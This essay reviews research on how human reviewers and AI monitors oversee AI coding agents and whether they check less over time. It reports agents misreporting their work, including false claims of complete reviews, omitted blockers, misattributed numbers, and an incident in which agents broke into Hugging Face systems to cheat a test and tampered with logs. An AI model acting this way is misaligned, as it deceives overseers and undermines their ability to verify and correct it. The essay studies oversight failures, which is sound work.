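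A reviewer who verifies a series of reports gets similar feedback, because each check confirms that nothing was wrong. If the effect carries over, the checks that justify trusting the reporter could also make the reviewer slower to recognise a fault in plain view. This would happen even to a reviewer who had no opinion of the reporter, so a missed fault, including one that researchers planted, is weak evidence that the reviewer trusted the reporter too much.

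### From gauges and X-rays to written reports

Of these experiments, the life-support task is most like reading an AI agent's report, because the aid gives a conclusion and the person must decide whether to open the evidence behind it. The gauge experiments are less similar, because an unnoticed malfunction disappeared after ten seconds. A report and the files behind it usually remain available, so a distracted reviewer can go back to them. X-ray images also stay on the screen, but the target is somewhere in the image, whereas a false report may contain no visible sign of the fault, as in the case of the database with missing tables. The research on rare targets therefore applies to reviewers who open the evidence. It has little bearing on those who read only the summary, because they would miss such faults however common they were.

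Competition between tasks probably applies best to reviewers, since most of them, like SaaStr's staff, have other work to do. But reviewers can put a report aside, while the people in the simulator could not put off checking a gauge, though this would help only if the reviewers eventually had time to read the report.

It is less clear how the benefit of alternating reliability applies to overseeing AI agents. People in the simulator could tell that the automation had changed because they saw more or fewer failures. An AI agent's reliability can change with a new model or tool while its reports keep the same format and confident tone. A reviewer who reads only those reports may see no reason to look more closely.

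## Do people check AI agents less as experience builds?

People who oversee AI coding agents usually check them at two points. During the work, an agent may have to ask permission before it runs a command, such as one that deletes a folder. At the end, it can submit its changes as a *pull request*, a proposal that someone can review and discuss. Accepting the changes into the project is called *merging*. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, keeps public records of pull requests, so researchers can follow the same reviewers through months of ordinary work, which was not possible in the simulator experiments.

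### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The group submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months, ending in July 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths.

Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last tenth. Requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the remaining reviews contained only comments. The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

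Approval rose for agents' code but fell for human code, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient about everything. In January 2025, they approved agents' code less often than human code in the same projects, at 30.7% against 37.8%. By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, and approval of agents' code was about ten percentage points higher. Agents' pull requests had not become smaller, so having less to read probably doesn't explain the rise.

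Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains the pattern. They argue that reviewers who had rationally learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. That argument is weak, because people who have good reason to trust a reporter normally save effort by inspecting less. The number of comments is also a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may leave none.

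The rise in approvals could account for most of the fall in comments. If approvals never included comments on particular lines, all the comments in the first tenth would have come from the 72.1% of reviews that were not approvals. The overall average of 1.01 comments per review would then mean 1.40 for each review that was not an approval. At that rate, the last tenth, in which 57.6% of reviews were not approvals, would have averaged 0.81 comments per review, close to the actual 0.79. Some approvals do include comments, so the rise in approvals probably explains less of the fall than this. Still, the fall in comments adds much less to the case for habituation than it first appears to.

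The evidence on workload is also ambiguous. The median time between an agent submitting a pull request and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. That figure includes waiting time, so reviewers may have had a longer queue and less time for each pull request. If so, some may have checked less because they were busy, even if their trust and attention had not changed.

### Did the agents' code improve?

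If the agents were writing better code, reviewers should have approved more of it. Developers updated the agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality over time. They did try to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of the date, since better agents should raise approvals from new and experienced reviewers alike. Approvals rose with experience but had little relationship with the date.

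This is only weak evidence against improvement. Half of the reviewers had about 17 reviews or fewer, and every reviewer's experience grew as the months passed, so the researchers could barely separate the effect of experience from the effect of time for any one person. Code could also improve with a reviewer's experience even if the agent never changed, because many reviewers check work that they asked the agent to do, and they may learn which tasks it handles well and how to describe them.

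*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) uses the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, to count how often programmers *reverted*, or undid, agents' merged changes within 90 days. The figures vary widely by agent.

| Who wrote the code | Share of merged changes reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
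| Devin | 14.5% |

Copilot is the most informative case because it was the only agent whose approvals clearly rose when Yu and colleagues examined each agent separately. Its revert rate did not differ significantly from the human rate, so reviewers do not seem to have accepted an unusual amount of bad Copilot code. However, both rates are averages for the whole period, so they cannot show whether the code approved in July was better or worse than the code approved in January. Programmers also revert a change only if they notice a problem with it.

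Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found some signs of improvement. They followed lines of merged code until the end of 2025 to see when somebody changed them. At any given time, a line from an agent was about 17% less likely to be changed than a human line in the same project. Among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025, the difference was 30%. Devin's code was no different from human code over the whole period, but its later code lasted longer. The overall difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted every line equally, which let a few huge pull requests dominate. Code may also survive because nobody has found its faults yet, although they found that bug fixes made up similar shares of the later changes to agents' code and human code.

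Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found less change over a longer period. Their paper, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, examined 9,428 pull requests by AI agents in Python projects, up to November 2025. They divided the time each project had used an agent into quarters and found that the share of pull requests merged stayed fairly stable. Much better code or much laxer review should have raised that share, so this is mild evidence against a large shift in either.

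*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general decline in oversight. In mid-2025, more than half of merged pull requests from AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human code. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this trend is the opposite of the one Yu and colleagues reported.

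The two results can both be true. Yu and colleagues studied what people did during reviews, while Agarwal and colleagues studied whether reviews happened at all. Projects could have started requiring review of every pull request from an agent while individual reviewers became quicker to approve. The studies also covered different periods, with Yu's ending at about the time Agarwal's figure for unreviewed code peaked.

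Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such trends can reverse depending on which reasonable definition is used. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the one who gave the agent its task. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that person counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they don't.

Reviewers therefore became more approving with experience, but the records cannot show whether they also missed more faults. A project could test this by planting the same faults in pull requests that reviewers check early on and in ones they check later. Researchers have run a similar test with permission requests.

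### Dangerous commands among routine ones

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual mode, users approve or refuse each command. In its automatic mode, an AI system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two modes. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the agent in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing harmful could run, because the experimenters had changed only the text the tester saw.

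The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

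The testers rarely caught commands that the automated check missed, although this is a common argument for keeping people involved. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If the testers had caught the 116 commands that the check missed at the same rate as the others, they would have caught about 17 of them. That they caught only six suggests that people and the check had trouble with the same commands.

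Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests. The check's performance did not change with the length of the session. The testers' decline is the clearest sign of habituation in the research on AI agents, because the experimenters knew which commands should be refused and could rule out that the commands had become safer.

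However, habituation during the session explains only a small part of the failure. If testers had kept rejecting 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would still have approved five out of six. Anthropic also did not report how it chose when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, so the later results may partly reflect less careful testers.

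The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more attentive, but they did not know that the experiment concerned dangerous commands. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers would catch such a command on a system they depend on.

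Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making automatic mode the default. It did not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but would have been useless.

Anthropic also examined real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. That would make manual approval look worse even if it prevented some harm.

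People did much better in an experiment with more obvious choices. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

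Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan described each action in plain language, while Anthropic's testers saw commands. More than a third of Yan's requests deserved some suspicion, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. The research on X-rays and baggage found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. But the two kinds of mistake are not equally serious, since someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may simply want it.

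Yan's results also complicate the idea that people approve too much because they receive too many requests. In a second group, an automated check approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the first group did, despite having far fewer requests to consider. A third group set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. But the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so even 18 requests may have been too few to cause fatigue.

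### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a single command. This rate is weak evidence of how attentive they are, because most commands are harmless. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% deserved refusal.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they have not fallen into the habit of agreeing to whatever it proposes. A plan gives them a choice about the direction of the work, and rejecting a poor one early can save a lot of time. But users may also reject a safe and sensible plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan they liked.

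Refusing a command is harder to justify, because the command's text may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A user would have to read the script to make an informed decision, and do the same for the next request.

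Many users avoid these decisions by turning off the requests. In the same study, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a request. Many of those rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks turned off.

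Users let AI agents run with full automatic approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used the agent for about 750 sessions.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of *turns* compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to a user's message.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run while watching it and stepping in when it goes wrong.

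Interviews support the idea that oversight can change form. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they oversaw agents in at least four ways: by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it as it ran, and reviewing the result. A developer who stops approving commands might put the same effort into a better plan or a more careful final review.

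Anthropic's figures do not show that more frequent interruptions make up for fewer approvals. Users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others users wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, which provide more opportunities to interrupt in each turn. An interruption can also come too late to prevent an action, such as a deletion, that the user could have refused to approve.

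The figures also don't prove that experience causes people to approve automatically. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic gives another explanation, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have wanted more automation all along and only later learned how to change the setting.

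More worryingly, the February study also found that on Anthropic's interface for developers, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agents' actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If people checked less only where a good record justified it, they would have little reason to check complex work less than simple work. But following each step of a complex task is much harder, so people may rely more on reviewing the result.

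### Why people say they stop checking

People who use agents give various reasons for checking them less, and often give more than one. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of those respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit the change. One interviewee's account closely resembles habituation. They had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". They also said there were too many requests to go through them all.

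Other answers sound more like justified trust. Of the respondents, 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably, and two interviewees said they relaxed after it had succeeded several times. Time pressure mattered too. One interviewee, describing work due in three hours, said, "I'm not going to read anything," and would instead test the result and release it if it worked. Salerno and colleagues did not report that anyone checked less to avoid spoiling a relationship, a motive that may influence audit committees.

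Most respondents said they checked more carefully when the risk was higher. For example, 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater control of the computer, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Checking less in general may do little harm if they do this reliably, but they have to read a request to discover that it is risky. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though its researchers had chosen ones that were clearly dangerous.

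People may also be unaware that their checking has become inadequate. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it carefully. Some had done so deliberately. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others realised only when something went wrong. One of them had become more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

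Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed a test that the participants could see. In the other two it passed the test but contained a hidden fault, such as ignoring refunds when adding up a customer's bill. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions.

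Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they did not fix it, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

Most of these failures happened even though participants did some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required test, but often what they did could not have exposed the fault, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence of the fault in only 35 cases, and in five of those they did not recognise what it meant. Someone who measured only whether people checked would have concluded that oversight was working well.

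In the experiment, people who often gave AI agents long tasks in their own work found about as many hidden faults as people who seldom did, so there was no sign that experience with agents had made them careless. With only 36 participants, though, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. Programming skill made a clearer difference, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixing 57%.

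A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the task came immediately after one that had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. The pattern is consistent with the driving experiment in which trust began to recover within seconds of a failure.

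Participants also improved during the session, fixing 28% of the hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Between the two halves, the researchers showed them which of their finished programs worked. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but several participants said that learning about their failures had made them check more carefully. People seldom get this information in ordinary work with an agent, because faulty work they have approved looks the same as correct work until something breaks.

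## Are AI agents' reports accurate, and does polish mislead their readers?

Approving an agent's work on the strength of its report does harm only when the report differs from what the agent did and the reader cannot tell. A report may contain an *error*, which is a false or unsupported statement about the work, or an *omission*, which leaves out something the reader needed to know. It is *deceptive* only if the agent wrote it that way to mislead. Researchers can find errors and omissions by comparing a report with the log of the agent's actions, but the log seldom shows why the agent wrote what it did.

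### False claims in ordinary work

Yang and colleagues looked for errors in agents' reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which programmers used coding agents on their own projects. A random sample of 500 sessions yielded 435 usable reports, one per session. One researcher compared each report with the session's earlier messages and actions, and another verified the results. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it asserted more than the records could support.

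Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. Yang and colleagues tested an automated checker on 2,356 claims from these reports, and the checker's published scores imply that 484 (about one in five) were unfaithful. A reviewer who checks only one claim in a faulty report can therefore easily pick a faithful one.

The 37% figure applies to this sample, not to coding agents in general, because the programmers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs. Some of the errors were minor, as when an agent correctly added four tasks but reported 14 pending instead of ten. But the researchers could not check every claim against the records, so they may have missed some errors.

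Even so, the figure gives reason to doubt some clean records. If every report had a 37% chance of containing an unfaithful claim, independently of the others, ten in a row would all be clean only about 1% of the time. A reviewer who remembers ten clean reports in a row may have an unusually good agent or unusually easy tasks. Otherwise, the reviewer's checks are probably missing this kind of fault, which means x in the earlier formula is small.

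Yang and colleagues used a different sample to learn what kinds of false claims agents make. It contained 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The agent had overstated what its work achieved in 69% of them. Misreported numbers, actions or check results accounted for 13%, faulty technical explanations for 12%, and work credited to the wrong file or version for 8%, with some claims counted twice. Users had noticed all of these faults, so the sample probably contains too few subtle ones.

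The report of the database repair described at the start is a typical overstatement, because the agent inferred from a real edit that the missing tables would exist. In another case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to a different place from the one the user's pull request was tracking. A third agent reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check result was for the previous version.

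A reviewer who asked these agents for evidence could have received a real edit, test result or health check. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. That assumption fails when the tests cover a different version of the code, or different conditions, from those in the report.

### Files that agents never opened

In ordinary sessions, researchers do not control the task and often cannot tell how much work it required. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses five tasks in which the agent had to review a fixed set of files: planning a software team's work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release.

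They tested 12 models. Eight were commercial, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4.6, and each ran in its maker's own coding software. The other four were open-weight, which means anyone can download them. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini refused three tasks. The files were short enough for every model to take in all of them at once.

A program searched the log of each run and counted a file as opened if even one distinctive line from it appeared there. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the agent's report alongside the list of unopened files, and judged whether the agent had claimed a complete review, admitted that it hadn't opened every file, or failed to mention this. The instructions had asked agents to explain the scope of their review, so wanting to be brief is a poor excuse for leaving this out.

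Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those runs the report was misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the unopened files. Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files so they could compare what the agents said with what the agents found.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
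|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as those that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, partly because admissions were more common in the proof-vetting task, where the defects were hard to spot. But their readers knew about the gap and could have the review finished. Agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the defects, so even a truthful claim of a complete review is limited evidence that the files are sound.

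Counting only false statements can make a model look more candid than it is. In runs where the model left files unopened, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review 10% of the time, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok failed to mention the unopened files in another 66% of its runs, while Opus mentioned them whenever it didn't claim a complete review. Counting both false claims and omissions, Grok misled its readers in 76% of these runs and Opus in 59%.

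Smyth and colleagues also ran a version in which the main agent had to delegate parts of the review to other agents. More of these reviews covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model. They cite Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 can pass on claims from such agents without verifying them. A main agent can therefore rely too much on reports, as a human reviewer can.

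Smyth and colleagues measured these rates on demanding tasks, with evidence scattered across large sets of files. They used such sets partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work.

### What short reports leave out

Most omissions are harmless, because a useful report has to be much shorter than the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with logs in 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so a low figure was inevitable. A report doesn't need to list every file the agent looked at, but it should say if the agent didn't read a file it should have.

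A report's level of detail was little help in recognising a bad session. In sessions where programmers later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the report was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked a language model to reconstruct each log from its report alone, as a rough test of how much a reader could learn from the report. The model scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

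Agents sometimes state a plan before they act. In the 2,646 sessions where the researchers could compare a stated plan with the log, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. If this result is right, a programmer who approved the plan may read a report that matches it and see no reason to check. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

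The measure behind this result is crude, however. It sorts everything in the plan, log and report into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and compares the order in which they appear. The departure from the plan and the report's resemblance to the log are both measured using the log, so a mistake in classifying the log could make both appear larger. This study and Yang's also use the same collection of sessions, so neither independently confirms the other.

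Newer models do not necessarily write more candid reports. In two tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models released in November 2026 failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. A reviewer who had learned to trust GPT-6 Astra's account of obstacles would have had no warning of the change from the new models' reports. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so how a company sets up an agent also affects how candid its reports are.

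### Why agents misreport

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses such omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". The model had encountered the obstacles it left out, but that alone doesn't show that it was trying to mislead anyone. A person can leave a known problem out of a summary through carelessness or poor judgement about what matters.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may produce false claims of completion without any intent to deceive. If the people or models that grade an agent's work reward reports that sound complete, the agent may learn to write such reports even when it hasn't finished. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always finished them. It would then have had no chance to learn to claim completion only when the work is done, and its false claims would appear only on longer tasks.

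Their experiment tested neither explanation, but OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, partly on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It said it had reduced the problem by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came later, yet their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. A model that learns to admit that a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it stopped early on a task it could have finished.

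*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined research papers written by AI agents, drawn from a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 submissions had passed an integrity check. The researchers labelled 256 numerical claims by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Readers can easily mistake such errors for invented results, which is how commentators tend to describe failed integrity checks.

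This could be ordinary confusion about which number belongs where. It could also be selective reporting, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite another study in which agents ran many similar experiments, submitted the best result and barely disclosed the selection. Researchers can't tell which from a wrong number alone, but they could learn more by testing whether the mistakes usually favour the agent, and whether they become more common when the agent does not expect a check.

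Stronger evidence of an attempt to mislead comes from an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which found that agents expecting someone to inspect their logs had tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked actions. Carelessness is a poor explanation for tampering with logs that the agents expected someone to inspect.

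### Checking reports against logs automatically

If the log is genuine, software can do much of the checking of reports against logs that human reviewers skip. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and look for support in the log. It follows a checklist based on the kinds of false claims they had found. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

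| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

The counts follow from the percentages that Yang and colleagues published. FaithDetector flagged 463 claims. A random sample of 463 claims would include only about 95 unfaithful ones on average, so a person who verified the flagged claims instead could catch more than four times as many with the same effort. About 3% of the claims that FaithDetector did not flag were unfaithful, compared with 21% of all claims.

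These results may make the checker look somewhat better than it is, because the same team defined unfaithfulness, labelled the claims and designed the checker. The team acknowledges that the labels and the checker may share mistakes. It also tested the checker only on sessions from public projects.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got much worse results from an automated judge. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, to decide whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not settle. When they checked 99 of its decisions by hand, they found 63 claims unsupported, but the judge had accepted 37 of those. One agent had said that all tests passed although its log contained no test run. They therefore drew no conclusions from the judge's overall finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. An overseer who uses such a judge without testing it could wrongly conclude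 that an agent is reliable because the judge accepted its unsupported claims.

Simpler software has a different weakness. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a check that only searches an agent's files for a reported number would accept 87–95% of the numbers that came from the wrong source. Their own checker also uses the surrounding text to work out which experiment the number should describe. Of the 85 claims it certified, 78 were traceable to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. The checker can reduce how many claims a person must verify, but an overseer who treated every uncertified claim as false would reject a lot of sound work.

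All these methods depend on a log that the agent cannot alter. Normally the software that runs the agent records its actions, which makes the log better evidence than the agent's report. The tampering in the Hugging Face incident shows that overseers need to protect the log before they rely on it to check reports.

### Does polish mislead readers?

Without such a comparison, readers may judge a report by how well it is written. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style or citations as a sign that an AI system's answer was accurate. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which an assertive tone made answers seem more factual without making them so. They also cite evidence that training on human ratings can make a model better at convincing its evaluators without making it correspondingly more correct.

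An experiment on persuasive explanations had less alarming results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each, either about whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the relevant facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right about 70% of the time. Some people saw no explanation of the prediction, while others saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one.

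The explanations had no significant effect on how often people were right, but people followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. More persuasive language did not increase this effect, and the effect seemed to fade with the most extreme explanations. The results suggest that whether people follow the AI depends more on having a readable explanation than on how persuasive its wording is.

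Explanations may have misled people even though the experiment found no effect on accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw explanations followed both correct and wrong predictions more often. Suppose an explanation makes people five percentage points more likely to follow any prediction. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, they gain 3.5 points of accuracy from its correct predictions and lose 1.5 from its wrong ones. The net gain of two points would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size.

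With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same change would raise average accuracy by 4.5 points, even though people would accept more of its rare mistakes, which are what matter to an overseer. If researchers report only average accuracy, they could therefore count a loss of vigilance as an improvement.

Other experiments give mixed results. Marusich and colleagues cite a review of many studies in which explanations often did not improve decisions beyond the AI's prediction alone, and a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations did help. They also cite work by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The explanations in Marusich and colleagues' own experiment supported the prediction that the AI had actually made, so the experiment provides little evidence about reports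 written to hide something.

The experiment also differs from the review of an agent's work. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, which reviewers rarely do. They were also given all the relevant facts and had no log to open, so the experiment measured whether they agreed with the AI, not whether an explanation made them less likely to check the AI's work.

A clearer presentation of the evidence can also raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who designed a display to help people find errors in an agent's steps. People who used it became more confident, but their accuracy improved less.

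Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent's report should include what the agent left unchecked. Making reports less readable would probably not help, since readers would still have to find this out themselves. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated version of the program it was meant for, then told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin froze when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues propose a report that gives the test result, mentions the simulation and adds that nobody has yet tried the plugin in the real program. Such a report could be just as fluent, and the reader would know what to check next. They have not yet tested whether readers would make that check.

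## Do AI monitors also relax?

An AI monitor does not get bored, and it can read far more than a person can. That largely removes two reasons people check less, habituation and lack of time. But a model that remembers a reporter's good record may still check less often. Models can also judge an action leniently for reasons unrelated to any record, such as having just taken the action themselves.

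### A game in which checks cost coins

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust between models by how often they paid to check one another. In the game, four agents each receive a simple arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes if one of them submits a password made up of all four answers. Each agent knows only its own puzzle. For the other puzzles, it sees which agents endorse an answer but not the answer itself.

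In each round, an agent can do nothing, pay one coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or submit a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game kills one agent at random. Agents start each game with four coins and keep any they have left if they escape.

Three of the agents ran on the model that Chen was testing. The fourth, D, followed a script, so Chen could control when its answers were right. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. This comparison separates trust from general caution, because a cautious model checks often with or without memory.

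When D was always right, four of the six models made roughly 60–85% fewer checks with a memory than without one.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, memory and a reliable D | Change | Average coins kept with a reliable D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 3.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 3.39 |
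| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 3.08 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 3.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 0.86 |

The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.4-mini's smaller drop was statistically significant. The other four drops were clearly significant, but Chen ran the reliable-partner condition only five times per model.

Most of the reduction was in checks on the other agents, which were copies of Opus. Opus aimed about 24% of its checks at D without a memory and about 12% with one. Its checks on D fell by about one per game, out of a total drop of 3.5. The models seem to have learned both that one partner was reliable and that the whole team's routine worked. One Opus agent cited a "perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in earlier games.

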